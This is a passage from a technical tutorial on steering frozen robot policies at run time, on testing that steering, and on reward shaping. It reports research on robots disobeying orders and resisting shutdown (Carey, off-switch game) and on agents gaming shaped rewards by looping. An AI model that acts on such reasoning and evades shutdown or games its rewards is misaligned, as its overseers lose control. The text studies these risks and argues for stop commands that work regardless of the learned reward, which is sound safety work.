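*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model write the score as a short program. The model divides the task into stages and writes a formula for each, such as the distance between the gripper and a cup's handle. On CALVIN, a frozen diffusion policy steered this way succeeded in 94% of trials with cubes and 87% of trials with drawers, switches, buttons and doors. DynaGuide and the method of Wang and colleagues had lower success rates in both groups of trials.

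VLS also copies promising samples and discards poor ones during denoising. When Liu and colleagues removed the gradient and kept this selection, the robot almost always failed, so success depended mostly on the gradient. The gradient's influence weakens as the motion improves, so the policy controls the final grasp. Liu and colleagues name the delay from generating many samples with repeated rounds as the method's main limitation.

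### Pushing toward higher values

The score can also be a Q-value. *QPILOTS* (2026) uses the earlier formula for reinforcement learning that stays close to a reference policy, with Q in place of the advantage and τ in place of 1/β:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(τQ(s, a))

Using Q instead of the advantage makes no difference, because the two differ by the same amount for every action in a state. Steering can therefore apply the same reweighting at run time that training would build into the policy's weights, and the program can remove it afterward.

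For a user's subgoal, Q would be the value of reaching W, which is −4 for going right at the fork and −6 for going left. Increasing τ by 1 then multiplies the odds of going right by e², or about 7.4.

| Strength τ | Policy that goes right 10% of the time | Policy that goes right 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 86% |

The policy that has almost stopped going right needs twice the strength to reach 86%. A stronger push also magnifies any errors in Q.

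Those errors can be large during denoising, because a network trained to value finished actions was never trained on half-finished ones. *QPILOTS* avoids this by first estimating the finished action as aₜ + (1 − t)v and computing the gradient there. In the example that starts at 1.0, the sample at t = 0.4 is 0.31 and its velocity is −1.58, so the estimate is 0.31 − 0.6 × 1.58 = −0.64. This is an average of going left (82% likely at this stage) and going right (18%), not a motion the robot would make. The paper's main version therefore trains an extra network to draw several possible finished actions, and bases the push on all of them.

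A derivation by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, supports this approach. They prove that, to sample exactly from the product, the push has to follow the gradient of

log(average of exp(−cost) over all the ways the policy could finish from here)

A program that scores only the current noisy motion, or a single estimate of its end, is using an approximation.

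QPILOTS averaged a 90% success rate on 50 simulated tasks. Its policy learned by imitating stored runs, and reinforcement learning trained its Q-values, first on the same runs and then on new experience. Ye, in *Steering Diffusion Policies with Value-Guided Denoising*, applied the same general idea to frozen diffusion policies trained by imitation. On Robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks, Ye reports substantially higher success rates than earlier methods that combined reinforcement learning with diffusion. These experiments used the task's own reward, so they measure how well value guidance improves performance, not how well it makes a robot follow a user's subgoal.

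Jiang and colleagues also address the delay caused by planning a sequence of actions at once. Their policy generates one action at a time and recomputes the guidance for each. In Push-T Chase, a difficult simulated pushing test, versions of this policy succeeded in 30% to 36% of trials, compared with 12% and 8% for guided policies that plan whole sequences.

### Starting from a draft

Users can often show roughly what they want, for example by pointing the robot to the right, even if they cannot control it precisely. A program can turn that input into a draft motion, add some noise, and have the policy denoise the result. The final motion stays close to the draft if the program adds a little noise, but a lot of noise erases the draft, and the policy then does what it usually does.

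Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, call the share of noise the control ratio and write it as γ, though it has nothing to do with the discount factor:

starting point = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

At γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 it ignores the draft. The following table shows how often the finished motion still goes right in the example with one number, where the draft is +1.

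| Control ratio γ | Policy that goes right 10% of the time | Policy that goes right 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% |

The useful range of noise is narrow, and an amount that suits one policy may fail with another. Tang and colleagues found the same in practice and describe partial noising as very sensitive to the amount of noise.

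Their alternative runs the flow policy backward. Starting from the draft at t = 1, the program repeatedly subtracts the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. This gives noise that the policy would turn into roughly that draft, and the program then denoises it as usual. Infinitely small steps would reproduce the draft exactly, but using ten steps introduces small errors, which in practice move the motion toward what the policy usually does. With an empty gripper, for example, a straight sideways draft tends to turn down toward an object, much as "move left" did for Chen and colleagues' arm.

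Tang and colleagues tested this with a Gemini model that chose the direction of each draft and an imitation-trained vision-language-action model, π0.5, that refined it. On each of 42 simulated tasks, π0.5 alone had succeeded at most once in 50 attempts. Running the flow backward raised success by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of these tasks, compared with 4 for partial noising and 3 for picking among samples. Carrying out the drafts without refinement lowered success overall, so the refinements were necessary.

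### RoboPrompt

Zou and colleagues trained a separate model with 0.77 billion parameters to turn a point, a trace or a direction into a complete draft of the movement. The model fills in what a line on a camera image leaves out, such as depth, timing and the angle of the gripper. To train it, they recorded 500 runs of varied, unscripted activity on their robot and worked out afterward which instruction would have fitted each movement. For a trace, they projected the gripper's next positions onto the image and joined them with a line. They also shifted and resized the instructions at random, because people draw imprecisely.

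The system applies one instruction over several rounds of planning and raises γ by a fixed amount each round. If a policy has ten denoising steps, γ might be 0.2 in the first round, then 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The actions depend mostly on the user's instruction at first, and depend more on the policy as γ rises.

The right schedule for γ depends on how soon the policy would undo the instruction. At the fork, an optimal robot has to take two steps against its preference before the directions become equally good. If it plans one step at a time and goes right only 0.2% of the time, setting γ to 0.2 for the first step and 0.4 for the second would get it through both in about 47% of runs. Keeping γ at 0.2 would nearly always work.

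Zou and colleagues found that even a few denoising steps could change the draft abruptly, so they combined random noise with noise they got by running the policy backward. This made the transition from draft to policy much smoother.

RoboPrompt was tested on three policies trained by imitation: a standard diffusion policy, π0.5, and FastWAM, which builds on a video model. The robot had to take bread from a bowl and put it in the left slot of a toaster, the right slot or a pot. Each policy was trained on 46 demonstrations per target, all with the same text instruction, so the instruction did not specify which target to use. The table shows average task progress, which gives credit for partly completed tasks.

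| Policy | No steering | Left slot | Right slot | Pot | Instructions per run | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 77.5% | 72.4% | 89.8% | 2.4 to 3.0 | 99.4% |
| Diffusion policy | 46.5% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 58.0% | 3.5 to 4.8 | 97.1% |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 52.3% | 2.7 to 3.2 | 100% |

The last column counts an instruction as followed if the robot moved in the indicated direction. The robot can do that and still drop the bread, so progress is much lower than the share of instructions followed. The near-perfect figures also reflect the low γ at the start, when the robot mostly carries out the draft.

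Unlike reweighting the policy's own motions, starting close to the draft can produce corrections that the policy would never make by itself. But it gives less protection against errors in the draft, so at γ = 0.2, a draft that runs into a wall may produce a motion that does too.

Six people who had never used the system tried it after a five-minute introduction, each doing five trials of putting bread in the toaster with π0.5. They made about as much progress as experienced users and much more than the robot did alone. But they had to intervene more often than experienced users, who could anticipate the policy's mistakes and prevent them. Zou and colleagues later retrained the policies on steered runs, which reduced the number of interventions.

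### Inserting action tokens

Some vision-language-action models generate actions one symbol, or token, at a time, much as a language model generates text. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) steer one such model, π0-FAST, by writing the first few tokens themselves. π0-FAST was trained by imitation, and its first tokens describe the broad shape of a motion while later tokens add finer detail.

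The user presses a key for one of six directions. The program converts the direction into joint movements and then into tokens, and puts the first few tokens at the start of the model's output. The model then generates the remaining tokens, using the camera images and the text instruction. As in the draft method, the user sets the general direction and the policy fills in the rest.

To find out how many tokens to insert, Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to pick up "the block" without saying which. They then inserted tokens pointing toward one of them. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the gripper traveled.

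| Tokens inserted | Robot takes the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

With one token, the robot did little better than the 25% expected by chance. Two tokens were enough, and adding more made the path less direct because the gripper tended to overshoot. When the researchers inserted two tokens later in the sequence, the robot still picked up a block, but it was more often the wrong one.

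Inserting tokens also corrected the robot when it misinterpreted instructions. For two of four text instructions, the unsteered robot always picked up the wrong block. With inserted tokens, it always completed the task. The inserted tokens made up less than a quarter of all tokens in the run.

Seven people then used the method for two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10% to 72.5%, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. The keys set a fixed speed that would probably have slammed the drawer, but the policy slowed the movement so that the drawer closed gently.

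The second task was to swap two sponges using an empty plate as a temporary spot, which requires remembering where each sponge started. The policy has no memory of earlier observations and never completed the swap alone. It made 16.7% of the required moves by itself, compared with 93.8% when users guided it. Users kept track of the sponges and left the grasping to the policy.

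## How steering fails, how to test it and when to refuse a subgoal

If a robot does not go through the door as asked, it may have ignored the instruction, failed partway, turned back or lacked the skill. These failures need different fixes, and a user can often tell them apart by watching where the run goes wrong.

| Failure | Visible sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy ignores the instruction | The robot moves as it would have without one | Give the opposite instruction from the same start and see whether the motion changes | Give the instruction earlier, change its form or steer more strongly |
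| The instruction triggers another trained behavior | The robot smoothly carries out a different task | Compare the run with tasks from training | Use wording from training, or a point |
| The policy follows, then fails in unfamiliar states | The robot starts correctly, then moves erratically or stalls | Compare its states with those in ordinary successful runs | Choose a subgoal closer to familiar states, or stop steering sooner |
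| The robot turns back | It reverses soon after the instruction ends | Note when the reversal begins | Keep the subgoal active until arrival, or place it farther along |
| The policy lacks the skill | It fails at the same step whatever the wording | Ask for that step alone from an easy start | Ask for something else, do the step by hand or retrain |

### Ignored instructions

A robot may do almost as well without instructions as with them. *LangForce* (2026) compared two versions of a vision-language-action model on 24 simulated tasks. The version that received instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials, and the version trained without them succeeded in 44.6%. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements.

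The training data can explain this. *Language2Drive* (2026) points out that if each scene comes with one recorded route and one instruction describing it, a policy can learn to reproduce the route from the scene alone. These models learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning could have the same effect. If a robot practices reaching G only from the fork and W only from other places, its position reveals the goal, so training never requires the network to use its goal input.

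A policy is especially likely to ignore an instruction that arrives in the middle of a run. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on single tasks. They let the robot begin one task, then switched the instruction to another at various moments. On average, the models completed the new task 25%, 30% and 40% of the time, and switching worked mainly early in a run. In the recordings, a robot already moving toward the oven had always gone on to the oven.

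The same researchers propose a check that does not require complete runs. It measures how much the instruction reveals about the next action in each state, a quantity called conditional mutual information. Suppose a user at the fork asks for W and G equally often. If the policy goes right 90% of the time for W and 10% of the time for G, the instruction carries 0.53 bits of information about the action. If it goes right 10% of the time for both, the instruction carries none. Steering is likely to fail in states with low scores.

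Many subgoals tell the robot how to do a task it is already doing, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether five imitation-trained models could use such instructions. After each failed run in simulation, another model watched the video and wrote a correction. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 fitted the actual failure. They then reran each failed trial from the same starting state in three ways:

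| Rerun | Success, general models (390 failures) | Success, models designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers, no correction | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correction added | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Opposite of the correction added | 11.8% | 3.4% |

The comparison with a plain retry exaggerates the harm done by corrections, because the corrected runs kept the random numbers that had led to failure. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which correct advice did little better than the opposite advice, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

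In another experiment, a second model monitored the robot and sent it instructions during the run. The success rate fell by about 1 percentage point when the model sent instructions only after detecting a failure, and by 13 to 17 points when it sent a new one at every check.

Sometimes the policy responds to the instruction but does the wrong thing. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions made a robot carry out other tasks from its training. The paper's method identified which task the robot carried out in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 for a method based on wording alone. *Language2Drive* cautions that a policy may also distinguish two requests but be unable to execute one of them. *RoboFollow* (2026) found that models often misunderstood the scene, and even when they understood it, their actions often didn't match that understanding.

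*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) strengthens the instruction's influence without retraining, by mixing the actions of the full model with those of a version that receives no instruction. It reports better instruction following and higher success for several models. Park, Kim and colleagues instead retrained their models with a description of each segment of a run. The robot then moved in the direction given by the correction in about 84% of trials, up from 53% (chance is 50%). However, success did not consistently improve, and none of the models could reliably follow a specified path around a transparent barrier.

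### Instructions that lower success

A sensible instruction can still make a robot fail more often. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a language model to give step-by-step instructions to π0.5, a frozen vision-language-action model that had learned by imitation. They also trained the language model to predict when it should leave the original instruction unchanged.

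Their method has three stages:

1. A video model describes what the robot is doing in 50 recordings of each task. The language model learns to give these descriptions as instructions.
2. Another model rewrites each sequence of instructions in 16 ways. The robot tries them all, then tries the best eight again. The language model trains on the sequence that raised success the most.
3. A small network learns to predict, from the first camera images and the task, how much the instructions will raise or lower success.

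Descriptions alone did not reliably improve success. After the first stage, the instructions raised success in the simulated training scenes from 51.2% to 55.0%, but lowered it from 89.8% to 81.2% in scenes where the background and surrounding objects were different. Trying out the rewrites helped more, raising success in the training scenes to 63.9%, but this search took at least 320 runs per task on the real robot.

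The predictions from the third stage can be wrong in new situations, so Jeong and colleagues set a stricter threshold for steering. They collect new test cases, keep those in which steering lowered success, and sort the predicted improvements for these m harmful cases from lowest to highest. The threshold is the prediction in position

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of harmful cases in which the system may steer by mistake, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 harmful cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th prediction. A new harmful case is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible positions, and only the top two reach the threshold, so the system steers by mistake at most 10% of the time. With fewer than nine harmful cases, k is larger than m and the system never steers. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the test cases.

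In simulation, this threshold cut mistaken steering from 38.9% to 9.3% of harmful cases. Overall success was 70.9% when the system always steered and 76.0% with the stricter threshold. The system also refused to steer in 32% of the cases where steering would have helped. The following results are for a real robot arm given reworded instructions, with 30 trials per entry:

| Task | No steering | Steering if predicted to help | Steering with the stricter threshold |
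|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two cubes into baskets | 6.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Put a cube in a mug and the mug in a basket | 16.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Put away a marker and a block | 30.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Put a bowl on a microwave and close the door | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.0% |

Steering seems to have hurt the microwave task, though a fall from 20 successes to 14 in 30 trials could be chance. In all these tests, "harm" means a lower success rate. If a user chooses the door as a subgoal because they want the robot to go through it, a system that refuses any instruction that lowers the success rate may overrule them for the wrong reason.

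### States the policy does not know

Following a subgoal can take a policy into states where its outputs are unreliable. In the kitchen test, for example, pushing the arm produced the highest following rate but the lowest followed success. *Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024) is unusually relevant here because it studies this problem with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

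A robot arm had learned to carry a cup without spilling. People who had watched it do this then used it to water flowers. They tilted the cup by turning the robot's wrist while the policy moved the cup along the flower bed. Tilting the cup put the policy in a state that never occurred in its successful runs.

The researchers' method is called IODA, for Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions. It gives the policy a familiar state in place of the real one:

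1. Record the states in successful runs like those the user has watched.
2. At each step, use a detector to check whether the current state is unlike the recorded ones.
3. If it is, find the nearest recorded state and give that to the policy.
4. Carry out the policy's action together with the user's.

The policy therefore moved the tilted cup as if it were still upright.

Eighteen people tried to pour beads evenly into five containers. After up to three minutes of practice and a demonstration, each person did the task once with each version of the robot: the unaltered policy, IODA, and a version called STOP that halted the cup's travel while beads were spilling. The researchers varied the order and limited each attempt to one minute. The ideal amount was 68 grams per container, and the error was the total shortfall:

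error = Σ max(68 − grams in container, 0)

IODA had the lowest error and came closest to what people expected. It differed very clearly from the unaltered policy on both measures, with Bayes factors above 10,000. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. IODA's advantage in error over STOP was less certain, with a Bayes factor of about 3, but people also finished much faster with IODA. The unaltered policy tended to move the cup away from the person once it tilted. Five people discovered that they could wait to tilt the cup until it was near the far end, so that the robot poured on its way back.

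Across all three versions, people poured more accurately when the robot behaved as they expected. This correlation does not prove that predictability caused the better pouring, since people may have judged the robot by how well the task went.

IODA works when the policy can safely ignore what is new in the situation. Here the tilt was new, and the user wanted it. If the cup had tipped over by accident, the same method would have kept it moving and spread the spill. If someone parks a cart beyond the door, a robot that acts as if it were in a familiar, empty corridor could drive into it. *Latent Policy Barrier*, which applies to imitation-trained policies, is more cautious and treats the states in expert demonstrations as a safe region to stay within. That would protect the robot but could also rule out the new use the person wanted.

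### Turning back and missing skills

Sheidlower and colleagues also simulated a robot that tried to return to its usual area. A program acting as the user steered it sideways toward subgoals outside that area, while the policy controlled its forward movement. Training had penalized the policy for leaving the area and for moving forward while outside it, so the robot stopped advancing once it was outside and could not reach the subgoals. With IODA, it reached all of them and then the final goal. A user who had seen only successful runs could not have foreseen the problem, because those runs never left the area.

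A missing skill is harder to fix. Jeong and colleagues tested 13 new combinations of familiar behaviors in simulation, and on seven of them no method succeeded even once. Users shouldn't expect rewording to help in such cases. Before concluding that a skill is missing, the user should request that step alone, starting from a position where the policy usually works. If the policy succeeds, the problem is probably how the robot arrives at the step.

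A plan may be impossible even if each of its steps is possible on its own. A robot that grasps a can from above may then be unable to fit it onto a shelf with little headroom. Pan, Hu and colleagues check plans against recorded demonstrations in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026). Their system represents a task as a chart of phases, such as reaching and grasping, and removes the paths that violate the user's request. It then replays the demonstrations on the new chart, discards those that no longer fit, and removes any step that no remaining demonstration covers. The low-level controller stays frozen. The robots followed the user's preference in 70.9% of simulated trials and 92.5% of real ones. If no complete path is left, a system like this could warn the user before the robot moves.

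Some skills depend on information that the steering method does not use. Camera images can show whether a robot is carrying a pipette to the right cup, but not whether it is gripping so hard that it releases the liquid on the way. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted images to choose the motion and predicted touch to adjust the grip. On three real tasks, using both raised success by at least 33% over using either alone.

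### A test procedure

The following procedure can distinguish these failures and measure how well steering works.

1. Write down what counts as following the instruction and what counts as completing the task. For the door, following could mean that the whole robot passes through W before it reaches G.

2. Run the policy without steering and score it by the same rules. This shows how often it would have gone through the door anyway.

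3. Use the same starting states for every method. *HUMANO* (2026), a set of simulated tests for humanoid robots, stores the simulator's states and reuses them for each policy. With a real robot, the tester can mark the positions of objects and mix up the order of the methods.

4. Add controls. The opposite instruction shows whether the content matters, and a retry with new random numbers shows how often the robot recovers by luck. Use new random numbers for the instructed runs as well.

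5. Give the instruction at several points in the run. *ReSteer* tests every switch between tasks ten times. For 10 tasks with 10 switching points each, that means 10 × 9 × 10 × 10 = 9,000 runs, so a test on a real robot needs a smaller sample.

6. Report all four combinations of following the instruction and completing the task.

7. Count the instructions in each run and the time the user spent on them. A method that needs ten corrections may be less useful than one that succeeds slightly less often with one.

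8. Recruit users who did not build the system, and report their first attempts separately. Sheidlower and colleagues' participants came from the university and the surrounding area, and only two described themselves as robot experts. Ask the users whether the robot did what they expected.

Matching the starting states also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose steering succeeds from 18 of 30 starting states and the unsteered policy from 10. If the two sets of runs were unrelated, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Now suppose the starting states were matched, and nine succeeded only with steering and one only without. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. This second calculation, McNemar's test, uses only the states where the two methods had different outcomes.

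Thirty trials still leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true success rate from the observed rate p in n trials:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z = 1.96. Jeong and colleagues' robot sorted the cubes in 18 of 30 trials, so p = 0.6 and the interval is 0.589 ± 0.165, or about 42% to 75%. The unsteered robot succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, with an interval of 2% to 21%, so steering clearly helped. The stricter threshold brought the total to 19, but a difference of one trial is too small to show which version is better. Even with 60 successes in 100 trials, the interval would be 50% to 69%.

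The formula assumes independent trials. Ten attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt by each of ten people, because that person may be unusually good or bad at the task. A study with several attempts per person should therefore also report each person's results.

### When the user and the value estimate disagree

A robot may be able to follow a subgoal that is a mistake according to its value estimate. At the fork, the detour through W adds 4 steps, but the user may have seen that something is blocking the left route.

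Suppose the obstacle is 3 steps along the left route and the robot cannot see it from the fork. The robot would walk 3 steps, return 3 steps and then take the right-hand route, for a total of 3 + 3 + 10 = 16. If the probability of a block is p, the expected lengths are

left: 6(1 − p) + 16p = 6 + 10p
through W: 10

Going through W is better if p is above 0.4. If the left route is blocked 10% of the time, the robot should normally go left, which takes 7 steps on average.

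The instruction is evidence about the block. Suppose users ask for the door 90% of the time when the left route is blocked, and a fraction f of the time when it is open. By Bayes' rule,

P(blocked | instruction) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f)

| Users ask for the door when the left route is open | Chance of a block after the instruction | Expected steps going left | Steps through W |
|---|---|---|---|
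| 5% of the time | 0.67 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 15% of the time | 0.40 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% of the time | 0.33 | 9.3 | 10 |

The same instruction should therefore change the robot's route if it comes from a careful user, but not if it comes from someone who often asks for the door unnecessarily.

Asking can be better than either choice. A reliable answer to "Is the left route blocked?" lets the robot take 10 steps if the route is blocked and 6 if it is clear. When the chance of a block is 0.33, asking reduces the average from 9.3 steps to 7.3, so the question is worth asking if it takes less time than 2 steps. At 0.67, asking saves 1.3 steps. The saving is largest at 0.4, where it is 2.4 steps.

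All this assumes that the user cares only about the number of steps. But someone may ask for the door because they want the robot to stop at reception. In that case, f measures how often people have other reasons for their requests rather than how often they are wrong, and the robot would be mistaken to treat those requests as errors.

### Should the robot obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its model, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to take it. Both have the same reward, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action counts toward it. The robot learns this from the orders. The person sometimes makes mistakes, but is less likely to make those that lose more reward.

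A robot that makes the best use of this information provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only if it expects another action to be better. It does strictly better unless the person never makes a mistake. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are actually best.

The average can hide losses for individual users. When the chance of a block is 0.33, a robot that goes left saves 4 steps two times in three and loses 6 steps otherwise. It gains 0.67 steps on average, but every user sees it ignore the instruction, including the one in three who was right.

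The result also depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others extra, irrelevant ones. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Those with extra features obeyed more often and still did better than if they had always obeyed. A robot that counts only steps is missing a feature if the user wants it to visit reception.

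Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience until the robots' models are better. They suggest starting with a trial period in which the robot always obeys. For each order, the robot works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. With the learning method they recommend, it nearly always should have. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying after the trial. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features.

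In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the check can fail when a robot cannot distinguish two actions whose difference matters to the person. Suppose the robot's model treats every trip to G as the same action, whichever route it takes. During the trial period, the user always sends it through the door, and the robot correctly predicts each time that the user wants it to go to G. It passes the check with a perfect score, but afterwards it always goes left instead of through the door.

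Carey argues more broadly that a robot with the wrong reward may have no reason to obey even an order to shut down. In one example, the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward. In half of those cases, it takes an action that loses the person 50 points, whatever the person says. This lowers the expected result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person can gain at best. If the designers program the robot to obey shutdown orders regardless of its reward, the person can expect to gain 0.9 points.

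A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *cirl corrigibility is fragile* accepts the problem but points out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. But a stop command that depends on the learned reward fails in the very situation where it is needed.

Another objection is that the person may not know everything the system knows. For example, the robot may have detected that the door is locked while the user is in another room and cannot tell. Milli and colleagues assume that the person knows the state of the world, so a perfectly rational person's orders are always right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI system assisting a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off, if the aim is to get the best result for both. Giving the two a limited way to communicate can even make the system defer less often.

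### Obeying, asking and refusing

These arguments favor obeying when the detour is short, the robot can turn around and nothing suggests the policy will fail. A mistake then wastes a few steps, whereas an unnecessary refusal defeats the purpose of letting people give subgoals. The value estimate can also be wrong, particularly on a route the policy rarely took in training.

The robot should ask if the answer could change its route and the expected saving outweighs the burden of asking. It could say, "The left route is 4 steps shorter. Do you still want the door?", which also gives the user information they may not have had. Suppose the chance that the left route is blocked is 0.33, and informed users repeat the request 90% of the time if it is blocked and 5% of the time if it is open. A repeated request then raises the chance to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.033) = 0.9. That is well above 0.4, so the robot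 should go through the door. The calculation assumes the user is not repeating the same mistake.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) builds a similar choice into a steering system. A model evaluates the policy's proposed actions, and the system measures how uncertain that evaluation is. If the user's request is unclear, the system asks for clarification. If none of the available actions is good enough, it retrains the policy. The system's guarantee assumes that it always predicts the outcome of each action correctly.

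It makes sense for the robot to refuse an instruction that would cause harm or that tests show the policy cannot carry out. The robot should then explain why and offer an alternative, such as another door. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) likewise recommends proposing another plan or asking for clarification, and overriding the person only when necessary to prevent harm. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) adds that operators must be able to reject a refusal because machines are sometimes wrong to refuse. It also notes that checking every command slows the machine down.

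A system that overrides users should also consider more than one possible goal. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) uses advantages to decide when an automatic assistant should replace a user's action, and in one test it calculated them over many possible goals because the user's goal was unknown. The assistant rarely interfered with an expert user, and it helped when the user's control was noisy. The users in that test were programs, so the results do not show how people would react.

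### Hard safety limits

A hard safety limit blocks an action regardless of the user's request or the value estimate. For example, a program could stop the robot from entering a stairwell. A large penalty can't guarantee this, because a strong enough steering bonus can outweigh any finite penalty.

The limit should be separate from the learned policy and apply to the final action, after steering. Some steering methods can produce motions that the policy would never have chosen, so a check on the policy's proposal would miss them. Carey argues for a small, simple module whose code people can verify, because it can keep working when the reward, the value estimates or the model of the user are wrong. The module still needs reliable sensors, since it cannot keep the robot out of a stairwell that they don't detect.

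A stop command should have the same protection. *Human Control* (2023) proves that if there is any chance that a system will ignore a shutdown request, using it would be worse than shutting it down under some possible human preferences. The proof relies on preferences that heavily penalize disobedience, so it shows that benefit cannot be guaranteed but does not show that harm is likely. Carey also shows that programming a robot to obey the command is not enough if it can avoid the places where the command works. A frozen policy cannot learn to avoid those places during use, but it may have learned to do so in training if interruptions lowered its reward.

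Some limits should apply only to certain tasks. In the flower-watering study, the STOP rule would have been sensible for carrying coffee, but it interfered with watering, which requires pouring. People worked more slowly with the rule than with IODA, though it still matched their expectations better than the unaltered policy did. A rule against spilling should therefore be a default that the user can switch off, while a rule against entering the stairwell should stay in force for every subgoal.

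## Turning subgoals into rewards

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps giving instructions. A user who sends the robot through the door every morning may prefer to train it to go that way by itself. Reinforcement learning can do this if a designer turns the subgoal into a reward. Training on that reward changes the policy's weights, so the robot keeps going through the door after the user stops asking, and it may also do so on trips where nobody wants it to.

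### How a reward for the door can go wrong

Suppose a designer adds a reward of 3 each time the robot enters W. Going through the door and on to G now earns −10 + 3 = −7, which is still worse than −6 on the left. But the robot can do better than either by repeatedly stepping away from the door and coming back. Each loop takes two steps at −1 each and earns 3, a gain of 1. If a run lasts 100 steps, the robot can enter W 49 times and finish with 147 − 100 = 47. The robot therefore learns never to reach G, even though the designer added the reward to send it through the door on its way there.

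Randløv and Alstrøm made this error in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. The same error occurs with language models that work on websites. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that if filling in a form field earns points by itself, the model learns to fill in fields repeatedly without submitting the form.

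### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Suppose state W has a potential of 3 and every other state has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot gains a reward of 3 when it enters W and loses 3 when it leaves.

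| Behavior | Reward of 3 at every visit | Potential of 3 at W |
|---|---|---|
| Left route to G | −6 | −6 |
| Right route to G | −7 | −10 |
| Stepping away from W and back | +1 | −2 |

With the potential, all three totals are the same as if the designer had added nothing. This is true of any potential, and the proof only requires adding up the extra rewards. If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, they come to

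[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

new return = old return − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

The designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, which removes the last term. The new return is then the old one minus Φ(s₀), and every policy starts from the same s₀. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and the best one is still the best. The same sum, started from any state, gives

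new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

so the gap between left and right at the fork is still 2. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version for tasks of fixed length in which the potential may change over time.

The final potential matters when a run can end because time runs out. If W keeps its potential of 3, a robot standing at the door when the run ends keeps the 3 it gained in reward, so it has a reason to wait there.

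### Faster learning, same route

Shaping can still make learning much faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which training then corrects. The best guess is the true value function, V. With Φ = V, the shaped reward for each step at the fork equals its advantage, 0 for left and −2 for right, so the robot can tell which way is better after a single step.

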